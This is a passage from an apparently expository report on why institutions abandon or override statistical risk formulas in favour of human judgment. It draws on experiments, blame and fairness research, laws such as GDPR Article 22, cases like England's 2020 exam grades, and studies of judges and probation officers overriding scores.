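Participants chose these methods themselves, so some of the differences may reflect who chose each method. But participants were randomly assigned to have either limited or free adjustment among their options, and those with the limited option made smaller errors overall. Small adjustments here barely reduced the model's advantage over unaided judgment, while unlimited ones reduced it by about a third.

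People also want a say when the predictions come from another person. In a further experiment, letting people adjust another person's predictions by up to five percentiles raised the share who used them from 21 to 41 percent. The same freedom raised use of an algorithm's predictions by a similar amount, from 46 to 69 percent.

An institution might therefore keep a good formula in use by letting its staff make small corrections. This is easy with a score but harder with an alarm, which either goes off or doesn't. The dam agency could instead let each district cancel a limited number of alarms a year, much like the group that could overrule the model on half the students. But the students and online workers who took part in these experiments had little at stake, and an engineer who believes an alarm is wrong may not accept that the district has used up its cancellations.

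Other remedies have weaker or less certain effects. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an overall effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm had a larger effect, 0.55. One approach they recommend testing is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful.

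### Credit, autonomy and jobs

According to Grove and Meehl (1996), professionals resist formulas for reasons that have little to do with errors. Some fear losing their jobs to a machine, or feel that a formula threatens their self-image as skilled judges. Others are attached to a favoured theory, or feel that a formula dehumanises the people it rates. Professionals also object that a formula can't treat each person as an individual or use qualitative information, although it can include someone's rating of a qualitative observation.

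Grove and Meehl based this list on long experience of arguing with clinicians, and did not measure how much each cause matters. Research on hiring has since tested part of the list. Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016), in *Threat of Technological Unemployment*, asked whether managers who use standardised hiring methods get less credit for the results. In their second study, people who hire for a living expected others to see them as having less control over a hiring decision if they used such methods. Those who expected this worried more about how others would value their work, and in turn were less willing to use the methods.

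NeoAcademic's *Hiring Managers Fear Being Replaced by IO Technology* (2016) reports that, in a study of practitioners, the hiring method explained 22 percent of the variation in how much control they expected others to think they had, but only 9 percent of the variation in how consistent they expected to appear. Consistency is one of the main advantages of a formula, so managers apparently expected to lose more credit for control by using one than they would gain for consistency.

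Autonomy also matters to people who don't fear for their jobs. Nolan and Highhouse (2014) studied it in *Need for Autonomy and Resistance to Standardized Employee Selection Practices*, using two experiments with a hypothetical hiring decision. Later researchers cite their work when they list lost autonomy as a reason managers avoid standardised methods. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, put a desire for agency first among the causes of algorithm aversion.

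This creates a conflict between autonomy and validity, which Neumann, Niessen and Meijer have studied in hiring. Managers are more willing to use a rule that leaves room for their judgment, but each time they use that judgment they can make the prediction worse. *Autonomy-Enhanced-Judgement is a Promising Decision-Tool to Improve Hiring Decisions* (Budzynski, 2022), a master's thesis that Meijer and Neumann supervised, argues for a compromise. One version is the hiring rule that adds the interviewer's impression as a fifth item, which gives the manager a say in every case but fixes how much it counts. The experiments with adjustable predictions suggest that even a small weight might be enough to make managers willing to use the rule.

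The evidence on jobs and autonomy measures only what managers say they would do, and it mostly concerns whether they would adopt a method they don't yet use. A plausible but unproven explanation for why an agency drops a method it already has is that staff whose decisions it replaced argue for getting them back. Suppose a district engineer used to decide which dams to visit and now visits the ones a formula selects. If she finds a dangerous crack, the formula gets the credit. When the agency next reviews its procedures, she has a good reason to argue, perhaps sincerely, that experienced engineers should decide, and she can do so without mentioning her own position.

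### The choice that is easier to defend

An official may choose an option that is worse for the organisation because it would be easier to justify if things went badly. Artinger and Gigerenzer, who have surveyed public managers about this behaviour, call it defensive decision-making. A defensive official could follow either the formula or colleagues, depending on which they would be punished more for ignoring.

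Suppose the dam agency has one team of engineers, which can visit only one of two dams this month. The formula has raised an alarm about Dam A, but the official's colleagues think it is fine. They are worried about Dam B, where the formula shows nothing unusual. Without a visit, Dam A has a 15 percent chance of failing and Dam B has a 10 percent chance. A visit prevents failure, and either failure would do the same harm, so the agency should send the team to Dam A.

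Now suppose that the official's career suffers by 100 points if a dam fails after colleagues warned about it, but by only 30 if it fails after the formula flagged it. Sending the team to Dam A leaves a 10 percent chance of losing 100 points, an expected loss of 10. Sending it to Dam B leaves a 15 percent chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 4.5. The official therefore follows the colleagues, and the agency is left with a 15 percent risk of failure instead of 10 percent.

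If we swap the two penalties, the official does the opposite.

| | Team goes to Dam A (follow the formula) | Team goes to Dam B (follow colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other dam fails | 10% | 15% |
| Official's expected cost if ignoring colleagues costs 100 and ignoring the formula 30 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Official's expected cost if ignoring the formula costs 100 and ignoring colleagues 30 | 3 | 15 |

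In the last row, the official's interest matches the agency's, but the two can differ. Suppose the colleagues have seen a fresh crack in Dam B and its true risk is 30 percent. The official's expected loss from following the formula is now 30 percent of 30, or 9, which is still less than the 15 from following the colleagues. The official therefore follows the formula for self-protection and leaves the more dangerous dam unvisited.

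More generally, let p be the risk at the formula's dam and q the risk at the colleagues' dam. Let F be the official's penalty for a failure after ignoring the formula, and C the penalty after ignoring colleagues. The official follows the colleagues when

q / p > F / C.

With equal penalties, the team goes to the riskier dam. With the first set of penalties, F / C is 0.3, so the official follows the colleagues even if their dam is only a third as risky as the other one. With the penalties reversed, their dam has to be more than 3.3 times as risky before the official follows them.

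The numbers are invented, but several things would change the penalties in a real agency. If a formula's alarms are usually false, an official has a ready excuse for ignoring one, which lowers F. A requirement to explain every override in writing, like the one in the debt framework, raises F. Colleagues who gave a warning can remind everyone of it afterwards, which raises C. The reactions of clients, the public and courts can raise or lower either penalty.

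Some indirect evidence suggests that the stakes matter. *When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was especially important, even though the algorithm was recognisably better than a human expert. Fear of blame could explain this, but so could a wish to take more care over serious decisions.

Nolan and colleagues' findings may also apply to blame. If others think a manager who uses a standard method has less control over the result, they may blame the manager less for a bad result, as well as giving less credit for a good one. Formulas should then be more attractive for unpleasant decisions. An online experiment with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany found some sign of this. Participants tended to delegate dismissals rather than promotions to an algorithm. None of this evidence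 comes from officials who had to decide whether to act on a risk alarm.

### What a panel offers its members

The members of a panel can negotiate a rating. Suppose one member of the dam panel wants to rate a dam "high risk" and another, whose department would pay for the repairs, wants "low". They can settle on "moderate" and agree to review the rating in the spring. They couldn't make that deal if a formula had given the dam seven points.

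People can still bargain over the formula's inputs. A slightly more generous spillway rating could lower a dam's score from six points to five, so it no longer triggers the alarm. Officials can also bargain over weights and thresholds when they write the rule, but they have to do so before they know which dams it will affect, or else quietly change the threshold later. A panel lets them negotiate each case openly, without breaking any rule.

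Judgment by a panel also spreads responsibility. In the payoff example, an official who acted alone in ignoring the formula lost 30 points if the dam failed. If a panel of five made the same mistake and split a penalty of 100 points equally, each member would lose 20. The total penalty would be more than three times as large, but each member would lose less than the official did. Blame may not be split equally, though, and a chair or a dissenting member may get a very different share.

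This account of panels is an inference from incentives, and the closest experimental evidence partly contradicts it. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which consumers were less averse to algorithms when deciding with someone else than when deciding alone. A stronger preference for neutrality in joint decisions explained the effect. People deciding together were also more likely to use the algorithm when their goals differed.

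The result suggests that the appeal of panels has limits, although it comes from consumers choosing something together rather than officials rating a risk. Panel members have good reason to prefer discussion if they broadly agree or each expect to get their way on the cases they care about, but members who distrust one another may prefer a formula because none of them controls it. For example, two states that share a river but distrust each other's engineers may both want a fixed rule for deciding which dam to repair first.

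## How do outside audiences push institutions towards human decisions?

Patients, employees, voters and courts also judge how an institution makes its decisions. In most experiments, they think less of a decision, or of the person who made it, when a formula was involved. The difference is often small, and giving a person the final say can remove it. After a mistake, however, audiences may punish someone more harshly for ignoring the formula than for following it. Laws and public campaigns have shifted authority from formulas to people more directly, but mostly for reasons other than accuracy.

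### Doctors who consult a computer

In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) ran four experiments on how people see a doctor who uses diagnostic software. In two of them, students imagined being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or blood clot. They read about a doctor who used no software, one who used an unspecified program, or one whose program came from a prestigious medical centre. A third experiment made the same comparison with 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. In the fourth, 131 medical students read about a doctor who used no software, followed its advice or overruled it.

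In every experiment, participants gave the doctor who used no software the highest rating for diagnostic ability. This held even when the software came from a prestigious medical centre or the doctor overruled it. Doctors who want to look capable therefore have a reason to avoid the software, however accurate it is.

Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, ran three more experiments to test whether patients object to the computer or think less of any doctor who needs help. According to ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), patients rated doctors more highly on several attributes when the doctors decided alone or consulted colleagues than when they used the software. Patients therefore seem to object to the computer in particular. But they were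 also less likely to blame a doctor for a bad outcome if the doctor had used it.

### Why employees find formulas unfair

Google's People Analytics department once proposed using algorithms to make hiring and promotion decisions. Managers could show that the method was more efficient and just as accurate, but the company's engineers rejected it. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) mentions this case before reporting five experiments on how people see such decisions about themselves.

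In the first, 199 online participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Either an algorithm or the division managers chose the workers. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of the managers' decisions at 4.92 and the algorithm's at 4.21, a gap of half a standard deviation. The gap did not differ significantly between promotions and layoffs, so the algorithm's lower rating wasn't just a reaction to bad news. Participants thought the algorithm used more factors than the managers did but took less account of qualities like leadership and attitude.

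The effect was much smaller among 1,654 employees of a private university who knew that changes to personnel procedures were coming. Those who read about a human team rated it 3.52 on average, and those who read about an algorithm rated it 3.35, a gap of 0.11 standard deviations. A randomly chosen employee from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second only about 53 times in 100. The criteria mattered slightly more than who applied them. Employees preferred decisions based on leadership, attitude and potential to decisions based on profitability, hours and completed projects, whether a team or an algorithm made them. An institution might therefore gain as much goodwill by changing the criteria in its formula as by handing the decision to people.

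Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) combined 73 samples, totalling 24,578 people, in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*. On average, people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones and trusted them less. The correlation with fairness was −0.13, which corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This gap is between the two results above and suggests a real but modest preference for human decisions.

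### How little a person has to do

People may accept a decision even if a human doesn't make all of it. Newman and colleagues asked 189 participants about four ways of setting annual bonuses. Two relied mainly on an algorithm, though in one of them a human resources team could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10 percent. The other two relied mainly on the team, which could consult an algorithm in one of them. Participants saw the methods led by the algorithm as less fair than those led by people. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that similarly small adjustments made people much more willing to use a model, but those people made the adjustments themselves, whereas employees gain no control when someone else can adjust their bonuses.

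Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to judge the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants saw a decision by an algorithm alone as less fair than one by a human, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even when the reviewer barely examined the case. The two results may differ because this reviewer could reject the recommendation entirely, whereas the human resources team could only make small changes.

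If so, an institution can satisfy its audience by making a formula advisory and having someone approve its results. The dam agency could have an engineer sign off on each alarm, and accuracy would barely change as long as the engineer rarely cancelled one. Audience pressure therefore better explains why institutions demote formulas than why they replace them. Chen and colleagues worry that a nominal review could make a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate, which they call "human-washing".

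### Who gets the blame after a mistake

Legal scholars have worried that officials will use algorithms to deflect blame. If a released defendant commits another crime, a judge who followed a risk score can blame the score, an excuse unavailable to a judge who ignored it. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this by asking Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone or after an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison.

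In the first two samples, totaling about 2,800 people, participants blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm (by 9 percent of the scale) or overruling it (by 6 percent) than for deciding alone. In a third sample of about 1,400, neither difference was statistically significant. Advice from an algorithm had much the same effect as advice from a probation officer. Many participants thought the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgment, which may explain why following advice did not reduce blame.

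Other experiments suggest that advice does protect the person who takes it from blame. In *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it*, which covers biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, participants held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed. The reduction was similar when a human adviser had contributed.

Public agencies don't seem to escape blame for discrimination by using an algorithm. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by people, and more responsible when the agency had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. Explaining the algorithm may not reduce blame much either.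 In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people blamed an AI system's developers and users for harm just as much when the system could explain its decisions as when it couldn't.

Radiologists face the opposite pressure, towards following the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

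How radiologists use the AI also affects whether people consider them liable. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 282 people considered the same missed bleed, which the AI had again detected. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's warning already available, nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the warning and again afterwards.

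In the earlier example of the two dams, these verdicts would raise F, the penalty for a failure after ignoring the formula. A severe penalty could push an institution to drop the formula. A hospital, for example, could stop using the AI so that a jury would have no AI result to compare with the radiologist's. It could instead have radiologists act on every warning, which would mean more follow-up scans for healthy patients, or pay for a second reading.

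It isn't clear why jurors were so much harder on radiologists than survey participants were on judges. One possible reason is that a bleed is either visible on a scan or not, whereas people expect a judge to weigh things that a risk score leaves out.

### When distrust leads to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict quantitative rules when powerful outsiders distrust them. A rule that anyone can check protects officials from accusations that they favoured friends or gave in to pressure. In Porter's words, "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Experts whom outsiders trust don't need this protection, so they can keep their discretion. Porter's argument is almost the reverse of what we would expect if outsiders generally preferred human decisions, since institutions under close scrutiny should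 then rely less on formulas.

One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs, but left the Corps much freedom in estimating them. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged its figures, and federal agencies gradually developed more uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis. Even then, the Corps could make a favoured project pass by estimating its benefits generously. The French state's engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but they belonged to a secure and respected elite, so they could treat the results as one consideration among several. In the 1850s, leading British actuaries told Parliament that no fixed calculation could replace their judgment about whether an insurance company was sound.

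Porter mostly explains why institutions adopt numbers, but the argument also implies that they would abandon numbers and return authority to experts when the experts' critics become weaker or start to trust them. The table compares this with the simpler view that audiences just prefer people to make decisions.

| What happens | If audiences prefer people | If Porter is right |
|---|---|---|
| Critics gain access to the dam agency's records | Authority moves to the engineers | Authority moves to fixed rules |
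| An inquiry finds that engineers ignored faults in a friend's dam | Little change | Authority moves to fixed rules |
| The formula misses a dam that then fails | Authority moves to the engineers | The agency writes a stricter formula |
| The public comes to trust the engineers more | Little change | Authority moves to the engineers |

To separate the two accounts, researchers could follow similar agencies after different scandals, some about biased or corrupt officials and others about a formula's notorious mistake. They could also compare states whose laws opened agency records at different times. Either study would need to count how often officials overrule the formula rather than rely on the official rules, because an agency might add a human signature and change nothing else.

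In Chen and colleagues' results, adding a human reviewer completely closed the fairness gap among White and conservative participants, but only partly closed it among Black liberals. This difference fits Porter's account better than the simpler view. People who have more reason to distrust the courts may find a human reviewer less reassuring, but Chen and colleagues did not set out to test that interpretation.

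The two accounts may also describe different audiences. The patients and employees in the experiments were considering decisions about one person and wanted that person's circumstances to count. The railways and rival agencies that challenged the Corps could compare many projects and wanted the Corps to apply the same standard to all of them. A formula may therefore lose authority when its main critics are the people it rates, and gain it when they are competitors or auditors.

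### Laws that require a person

The law can also require a human decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence before the Wisconsin Supreme Court because the judge had considered his high-risk rating from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool. He argued that he couldn't challenge the rating properly because the tool's developer kept its method secret. The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider such scores, but ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must have other reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn the judge about its limitations, including the secrecy of the method and concerns about how it rates minority defendants.

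Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

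In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. This made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the formula recommends.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and courts. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limitations, disregard or reverse their results, and stop them. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027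 for systems in areas such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The AI Act probably doesn't cover a simple points system that people wrote by hand, but Article 22 of the GDPR can cover one that rates people. None of these rules requires evidence that a person would predict better than the formula. Their purpose is to give people reasons for a decision and a chance to contest it. A change made to comply with them may be justified on those grounds even if it makes predictions less accurate.

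### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Public campaigns have forced many institutions to give up algorithms altogether. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted to end. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them by then. The campaigns tended to go through six phases, which the researchers call discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death, but could skip or repeat some.

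Pittsburgh's predictive policing programme is a good example of public pressure on a city to stop using an algorithm. The city began testing the programme in February 2017 without telling the public, who learned of it in October 2018 when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an evaluation. Students requested city records to find out what was wrong with the programme, then spread their criticism through online teach-ins and a petition with 3,600 signatures. The city responded in June 2020 that the pilot had ended, and in September the council voted to ban predictive policing.

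Publicity seems to have made a large difference. Oregon's human services department dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after the Associated Press reported on such tools. Consumer products were abandoned faster than government systems used on people who might not know about them. Court cases usually took years. Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, but few explained why, so we can't tell how much criticism mattered compared with cost or other private reasons.

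Johnson and colleagues looked for algorithms that critics accused of causing harm, partly by searching databases of AI incidents, and selected cases with enough public documentation. A formula that worked well and attracted no complaints could not have been included. The cases therefore don't show that institutions drop formulas that predict better than people, and 24 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed. Johnson and colleagues also count an algorithm as abandoned if just one of the places using it gave it up.

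Many of the 40 algorithms weren't risk signals. Eleven of the cases involve facial recognition or similar surveillance, and four involve chatbots. Some of the algorithms that did predict risk did so badly. Outside researchers found that a widely used warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was less accurate than its developer, Epic, had reported and raised many false alarms. Epic rebuilt the model, a reasonable response to its poor performance.

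### England's exam grades in 2020

One of the 40 cases did involve a direct choice between a formula and expert judgment. In 2020, the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. It asked the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the overall distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. For A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places, teachers ranked their students in each subject and submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved.

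For large classes, Ofqual's formula used the teachers' rankings of students but not the teachers' grades. It started with the grades the school's students had received in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted these for how well the new students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

For example, suppose 10 percent of history students at a school usually get an A, 30 percent a B, 40 percent a C and 20 percent a D. If this year's class has 20 students whose earlier results are similar to those of past classes, the top two get an A and the next six get a B. The third-ranked student gets a B because of the school's past grades, even if she would have earned an A in the exam.

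Past results are a poor guide to grades in very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone in classes of about five students or fewer and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. Teachers generally gave higher grades than the formula did. Private schools have more small classes, so their students benefited more from this exception.

Students received their results on 13 August. The formula had lowered almost 40 percent of the teachers' grades, and students protested in the streets. Only their schools could appeal, and only on limited grounds. On 17 August, Ofqual announced that students would receive their teachers' grades, or the formula's where those were higher. About 25 percent of A-level grades had been A or A* in 2019. The share would have been about 28 percent under the formula, and it rose to about 38 percent after the change.

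We can't know which method was more accurate, because nobody took the exams. Ofqual had tested its formula on results from 2019, but it had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it used the order of students' marks instead. This made the test easier than the real task. Teachers' forecasts also had a poor record. The economist Gill Wyness found in 2016 that only 16 percent of university applicants achieved the grades their teachers had predicted for their three best A-levels, and most did worse. Ofqual therefore gave the decision to teachers without evidence that they were more accurate, though it also had little evidence for its formula.

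Each explanation of audience pressure fits part of this case. As Porter would expect, Ofqual chose a uniform rule when it was under pressure to stop teachers from inflating grades. Once the results came out, its most important critics were students, who could see what the rule had done to their grades.

### What the campaigners had right

A formula can predict better than people on average and still treat someone in a way we wouldn't accept from an official. Arkansas introduced an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled residents would receive, and it severely cut many residents' hours. Johnson and colleagues report that nobody in the state could explain to one resident why the hours had fallen. State officials resisted calls to drop the system, and it ended only after three years and a state court ruling. In 2023, the state agreed to pay $460,000 to three residents, while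 hundreds of others who had lost care got nothing.

An explanation also helps people find mistakes. If a resident doesn't know that the formula recorded the wrong illness, they can't correct it, and the state won't learn about the error. Appeals can improve a formula as well as protect the person appealing, but they aren't much use if they're too expensive. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement over a similar algorithm.

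Average accuracy can also hide unequal treatment. One American algorithm selected patients for extra medical help by predicting how much their care would cost. Researchers found that this disadvantaged Black patients, because the health system spends less on them than on equally sick White patients. The algorithm could have predicted costs very accurately and still been a poor guide to who needed help.

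Giving the decision to people doesn't necessarily solve these problems, since a nurse can also be biased or fail to explain a decision. Johnson and colleagues found, though, that some organisations that introduced algorithms disliked human judgment because it was too kind. They thought nurses had "too much empathy" to cut care hours, or that leasing agents had too much to raise rents. Campaigners in such cases objected to the cuts and the higher rents, so a more accurate formula would not have satisfied them.

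## Do officials improve on a risk score when they overrule it?

Laws that require a human decision also let someone overrule the formula. In criminal justice, where researchers have the most data, officials who do so usually make the predictions worse. Bank examiners and child-welfare workers have done better, but the examiners were overruling a crude formula and the child-welfare workers a faulty one.

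Officials in these studies have an easier task than most of the experts whom researchers have compared with formulas since Burgess. They see the score first and need to depart from it only when they think they know better. If Meehl's "broken legs" (decisive facts that the formula leaves out) are common and officials can recognise them, overrides should improve accuracy.

### Probation and parole officers

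US federal probation officers use a points system, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to predict whether people under their supervision will commit another crime. It scores each person from 0 to 18 based on fifteen facts, and the score determines which of four risk levels they are in. An officer can choose a different level if a supervisor approves. In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment and compared how well the original and adjusted levels predicted new arrests.

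Officers overrode the risk level for 27,480 people, or 10.6 percent, and nearly always raised it. The adjusted levels predicted arrests less well than the original ones. Within two years, police arrested 15 percent of the people whose level officers had overridden, compared with about 19 percent of everyone else.

That comparison is a little unfair to the officers, since nearly half of the people with an override had started at the lowest level. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten made a fairer comparison in 2016, using 58,524 federal assessments. People whose level an officer had changed reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original level. If the officers had seen a danger that the score missed, those people should have reoffended more often.

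A hypothetical example shows why such overrides reduce accuracy. Suppose 100 people are rated low risk, of whom 10 will reoffend, and 100 are rated high risk, of whom 40 will. Accuracy is often measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and these ratings score 0.70. Suppose officers then move 30 people from low to high, and three of them reoffend, the same 10 percent rate as in the original low-risk group. The score falls to 0.64, the reoffending rate in the high-risk group drops from 40 to 33 percent, and officers have 30 more people to watch closely.

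The officers' overrides may be better than these results suggest. When an officer correctly raises someone's risk level, closer supervision may prevent a new crime, which makes the override look like a mistake. Officers may also care more about how serious a new crime would be than how likely it is, whereas the score predicts arrests of any kind. Almost half of the federal overrides came under a policy for people convicted of sex offences.

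Cohen and colleagues review a 2016 Canadian study of 388 young offenders by Schmidt and colleagues. Staff had overridden the risk level of 74 percent of those with sex offences and 42 percent of the others, always upwards. The adjusted levels were worse than the originals at predicting violent and sexual offences as well as non-violent ones, so concern about serious crimes doesn't explain the results.

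Other studies in the same review had similar results. Among 26,150 Canadian adults, overrides made predictions less accurate for every kind of reoffending that Wormith and colleagues measured. Among 11,008 young people in Ohio, the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. None of the studies found that overrides improved on the formula's accuracy.

Parole officers in Georgia may have used their discretion better. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parolees whose risk scores were next to a boundary between two levels of supervision. Officers followed the score for 6,157 parolees, 62 percent of whom were re-arrested within three years. They chose closer supervision for 1,254, of whom 55 percent were re-arrested, and looser supervision for 941, of whom 63 percent were re-arrested. After adjusting for the parolees' backgrounds, the study found that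 closer supervision was associated with a re-arrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower, while looser supervision made no detectable difference.

The officers were using their time well if closer supervision helped the parolees they chose to watch and looser supervision did no harm to the others. But they didn't choose at random. The parolees they watched more closely had more convictions for violence than those for whom they followed the score, but they also had fewer arrests for drugs and property crime and were slightly older, so police might have arrested fewer of them anyway. Assamidanov and Powell report that parolees were assigned to officers at random, but this doesn't remove the problem, because their main comparison is between parolees with and without an override. Closer supervision might also reduce re-arrests for anyone near the boundary, so to show that the officers chose well,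 researchers would have to compare the parolees they chose with others moved up at random.

### Bail judges compared with the formula

Bail decisions allow a cleaner test because the law often gives judges a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges there must release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again before trial. A formula scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. Judges departed from the recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

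A judge may overrule the formula just because he or she is stricter or more lenient, without disagreeing about who is most dangerous. Suppose the formula would release 84 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those would commit misconduct, or about 14 percent. A strict judge releases only 70, of whom eight do, or about 11 percent. The judge seems to have predicted better. But if the formula had also released only 70, choosing those with the lowest scores, perhaps only seven would have done so, or 10 percent. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the formula at the same release rate:

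effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the formula had released the same share.

A positive result means the judge predicted worse than the formula. The court assigns cases to judges roughly at random within a shift, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate the second rate from the cases of lenient judges. For each possible cutoff score, they plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.

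On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the formula. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the formula, and 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. About 15.9 percent of the defendants the judges released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate, but it would have raised the number of defendants committing misconduct from about 132 to 147 per 1,000, because the judges released only 83 percent of defendants.

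The 69 percent figure is only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90 percent figure is firmer. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the formula when Angelova and colleagues extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the outcome most favourable to the judges beyond that point. The judges also don't seem to have been sacrificing overall accuracy to prevent the worst crimes, since 91 percent did worse than the formula when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

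These judges, however, had little chance to learn more about the defendants. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report that included the score, the facts behind it, a description of the charges, and sometimes a court officer's concerns. The hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. The results are therefore strong evidence against overruling a score after a quick look at the file, but weaker evidence against doing so after a long interview.

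### What the better judges did differently

About 10 percent of the judges did better than the formula. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so this was not just luck. The better judges overrode the formula about as often as the others, and neither years of experience nor political party predicted who they were. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

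Weaker judges seem to have responded more to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores. This didn't detectably reduce misconduct. In a survey, weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while better judges said they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances.

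A court might want to let only the better judges override the formula, much as Meehl proposed keeping a record of how often experts' exceptions turn out to be right. But those judges would be hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who did better than the formula, but even with about 600 cases per judge on average, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably. An agency whose officials each make 20 overrides a year would have far less data on each official.

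The court could instead add the better judges' reasons to the formula, for example by having a clerk record every defendant's drug use.

### Judges who pay the score little attention

Many judges make little use of risk scores. Stevenson found in 2018 that a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail increased releases only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

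Accuracy is harder to assess in sentencing, because a judge may want to punish, deter or show mercy as well as prevent future crimes. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges often departed from the risk tool when it would have led to longer sentences for young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but a judge may also think they are less to blame, so such an override doesn't show that the judge predicted badly. Virginia judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

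In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scores people awaiting sentencing from 0 to 18 on their risk of reconviction. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials there and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". The state sentencing commission's initial analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

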